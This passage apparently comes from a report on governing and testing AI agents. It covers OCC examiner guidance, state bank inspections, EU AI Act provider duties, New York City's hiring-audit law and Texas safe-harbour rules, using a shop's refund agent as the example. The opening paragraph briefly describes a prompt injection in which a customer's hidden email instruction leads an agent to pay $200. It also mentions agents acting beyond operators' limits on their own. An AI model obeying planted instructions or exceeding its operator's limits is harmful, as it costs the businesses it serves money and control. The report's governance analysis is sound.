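The advice leaves out some incidents that a shop would care about. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. If a customer hides an instruction in an email and the agent obeys it by paying $200, the shop loses the money, but the payment isn't a control incident because an attacker directed it.

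### The OCC's framework for examiners

No one enforces a NIST document, but bank examiners visit banks regularly and can ask to see records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a guide to AI on 4 November 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) covers AI use in ordinary banking, including customer service and payments.

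The guide has 16 components, among them permitted use, human oversight, vendor risk and testing. It creates no new obligations for banks, and they aren't expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank that knows what an examiner may ask will probably prepare answers.

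The guide's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. It includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may base the classification on the possible consequences, how much authority the agent has, and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In an OCC example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

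By this reasoning, the refund agent would probably start in a low tier, while an employee approves every payment, and move up once it pays refunds without approval. A higher refund cap would be another reason to move it up, even if the model had not changed. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds other factors, such as whether an action can be reversed and how sensitive the data are.

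The guide recommends no single amount of testing. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how much is at stake, and high-consequence uses may warrant more independent validation. The OCC groups testing with vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge as sources of evidence that a bank's controls still work. Independent challenge generally means that someone who neither built nor bought the agent questions the evidence for it. If a bank relies on its vendor's test results, that person could ask which customers the vendor left out of the tests and re-mark some of the transcripts.

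Several of the guide's other suggestions would suit any release gate. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and give named people the authority to approve it at what Morrison Foerster called "meaningful lifecycle gates". The bank may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. The guide uses "may" and "could" throughout, so an examiner can't fault a bank merely for departing from it.

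### Small banks

The framework scales for small banks, but it sets no fixed threshold. Examiners should use their judgement, considering a bank's size, complexity and risk profile, and what its AI can do. A community bank whose model drafts newsletters should get few questions, but one that lets an agent move customers' money may be examined more closely despite its size.

The main US guidance on risk from banks' models is more specific about size. The OCC and its fellow regulators expect the April 2026 version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers testing and the validation of vendors' products but excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing so quickly. Like the November guide, it contains no enforceable standards, according to the OCC (2026).

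American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that removing an unsuitable framework without replacing it leaves banks to guess. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that earlier model guidance was legally a rule. The November guide partly answers the objection by listing what examiners may consider, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

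State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners at a small bank are therefore more likely to use the states' version than the OCC's.

### How an examiner's question reaches a vendor

Suppose the integrator that built the kitchenware shop's agent also sells a community bank with 60 employees an agent that refunds overdraft fees of up to $35. An examiner asks the bank what the agent may do, how the bank tested it and who can stop it. The bank didn't build the agent, so it sends the questions to the integrator. If the integrator has no dated test results or list of permissions, it has to produce them or risk losing the client.

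Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, has already advised banks to prepare for such questions. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), he urges them to document what their AI tools may do, which customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down. He also tells them to review vendor contracts, particularly where agents can change account records or carry out transactions. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about vendors and kill switches in routine examinations by the summer.

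The kitchenware shop benefits from this even though it has no examiner. Once the integrator has written a test report for the bank, preparing a similar one for the shop costs less, and the shop can ask for the same off switch. The pass mark is harder to reuse, because the bank can reverse a mistaken $35 credit the next morning and so might tolerate errors through which the shop would lose a casserole dish and a customer.

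The pressure may also be weakening. In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation, such as a missing test report. A small bank's agent that issues $35 refunds might never become a material financial risk, so the examiner may have less reason to press for the report. The examiner would have more reason to press for one if the agent approved loans.

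### When the EU AI Act requires a test

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a release gate for high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain purposes in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and other listed areas, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An ordinary refund agent isn't on the list. For such an agent, the act mainly requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

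If a shop in the EU wants an agent to rank applicants for its warehouse jobs, the EU AI Act treats this as a high-risk use. Article 9 requires tests before the system goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A company that chose its pass mark after seeing the results would break this rule.

The act doesn't supply the thresholds, so the provider chooses them. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, where a buyer can at least read it. Most providers of high-risk systems may carry out the whole assessment themselves:

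| High-risk system | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it has fully applied recognised European standards; otherwise generally an outside body |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its existing rules, often an outside body |

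For the hiring agent, the integrator would check its own quality-management system, examine its technical documents, and confirm that its design process and its plan for monitoring the agent match those documents. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the agent in an EU database. If it later made a substantial modification, it would have to repeat the assessment. The integrator would run this release gate itself, but the law would require it. The integrator must keep the documents for ten years, and the authorities can demand them, so inventing a test result would be much riskier here than in a sales brochure.

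### Who is the provider?

The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An integrator that sells the hiring agent under its own brand is the provider, even though another company trained the language model. If the shop commissions the agent and runs it under the shop's name, the shop could be the provider instead.

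A company can also become the provider of somebody else's system if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident. If an employee adds "also rank these job applications" to the refund agent's instructions, the shop may have become the provider of a high-risk system. The clause in the shop's contract that requires a signature for new tools should therefore also require one for new purposes.

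A shop that only uses the integrator's hiring agent is a deployer and has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions for use, assign a competent person to oversee the agent, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. Most of these duties begin after the release gate, and the shop doesn't have to repeat the provider's tests.

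### Relief for small firms and the dates

Small firms must meet the same safety requirements as large ones, but they may use a simplified form for technical documents. They also get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise the testing of new systems. Firms with fewer than ten employees and low turnover may follow parts of the quality-management rules in a simplified way.

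Fines are also lower for small firms. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small one. An integrator with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €60,000, which is still enough to discourage it from signing a false declaration.

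The EU AI Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices, such as some forms of manipulation, took effect in February 2025, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI followed on 2 August 2026. The 2024 text also set August 2026 as the deadline for the high-risk rules on listed uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these two deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Guides to the act differ depending on when they were written, so an integrator should take its deadline from the current consolidated text.

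### Compulsory tests in the United States

No general American law requires the kitchenware shop to test its refund agent before use. Some activities do have compulsory gates, such as the approvals in Utah's medical pilots. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, sets another for software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit.

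The city's law requires an auditor independent of the seller to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it picks 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 0.5. The employer must publish that ratio, but the law sets no minimum. An employer can therefore still use a tool with a bad result, though doing so may make it liable under a separate anti-discrimination law.

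### State laws that reward following NIST or ISO

Some states offer a defence in court to companies that follow a recognised framework. The most relevant law is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can defend itself if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk, which could presumably include ISO/IEC 42001. Separately, a company can use the defence if it finds the violation through testing, which gives an integrator a direct reason to look for failures in its own agents.

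The defence is narrow because the Texas act mainly bans AI that someone builds or uses with a harmful intention, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. A shop doesn't violate it when a refund agent misreads a date, so the shop needs no defence under this law, and the act wouldn't protect the shop from the customer's own claim. It is also unclear what "substantially complies" means for a profile with more than 200 optional suggestions. The law refers to the profile's most recent version, so a firm that relies on the defence has to keep track of NIST's changes.

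Colorado's 2024 AI act, which concerned discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending, included a broader protection for companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 while debate over its content continued, so a firm should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 defence.

Older laws give credit for cybersecurity. Since 2018, an Ohio company whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 series, has had a defence against certain claims after a data breach. Texas passed a law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. It protects them from punitive damages after a breach if they had a suitable security programme, and what counts as suitable depends on size:

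- With fewer than 20 employees, simple measures such as password rules and staff training are enough.
- With 20 to 99 employees, the business needs a basic set of controls published by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation.
- With 100 to 249 employees, it needs a full framework, such as NIST's or ISO 27001.

A Texas shop with 40 employees would need the basic set. If its refund agent leaked card details, the law could protect the shop from punitive damages but not from having to compensate customers for their actual losses. The law is still a useful model for AI because it specifies which list a firm of a given size should follow.

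### Voluntary guidance and the missing number

Supporters of voluntary guidance can argue that a small firm should spend its money on tests instead of lawyers. A kitchenware shop whose worst likely error costs $50 doesn't need a bank's controls, and a law covering both would probably burden the shop or be too lenient on the bank. Agents also change faster than legislation. NIST can revise a profile within a year or two, and an integrator can ignore advice that doesn't fit its product. If the law required a certificate for every refund agent, many small firms would buy the cheapest one or use an agent without telling anyone.

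The argument is weaker for the pass mark. NIST lets each organisation set its own, reasoning that it knows its circumstances best. The shop knows what a wrongful refund costs, but it may never have worked out what failure rate it can accept or how many tests are needed to check that rate. If the guidance gives no pass mark, the integrator will usually set it. The integrator can do the arithmetic, but it may prefer a lower pass mark than the shop needs.

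Legal requirements alone wouldn't solve this. The EU AI Act requires thresholds to be fixed before the test but lets the provider choose them. New York City requires an outside auditor and a published result but sets no minimum. Both a threshold fixed in advance and a published result would help the shop, and a small firm can get much the same through its contract if it knows to ask.

A better form of voluntary guidance would give small firms a default. For agents that pay refunds of up to $50, for example, NIST or a trade association could suggest that the agent make no wrongful payments in 150 tests where the customer isn't entitled to the money, and that anyone accepting less give a written reason. The shop could still choose another number, but the integrator would have to explain why its own was lower. The default would also need to specify the test scenarios and how to mark the results.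 It would be wrong for some firms, such as a shop selling $2,000 copper stoves, which gets fewer but more inventive claims and might need entirely different tests.
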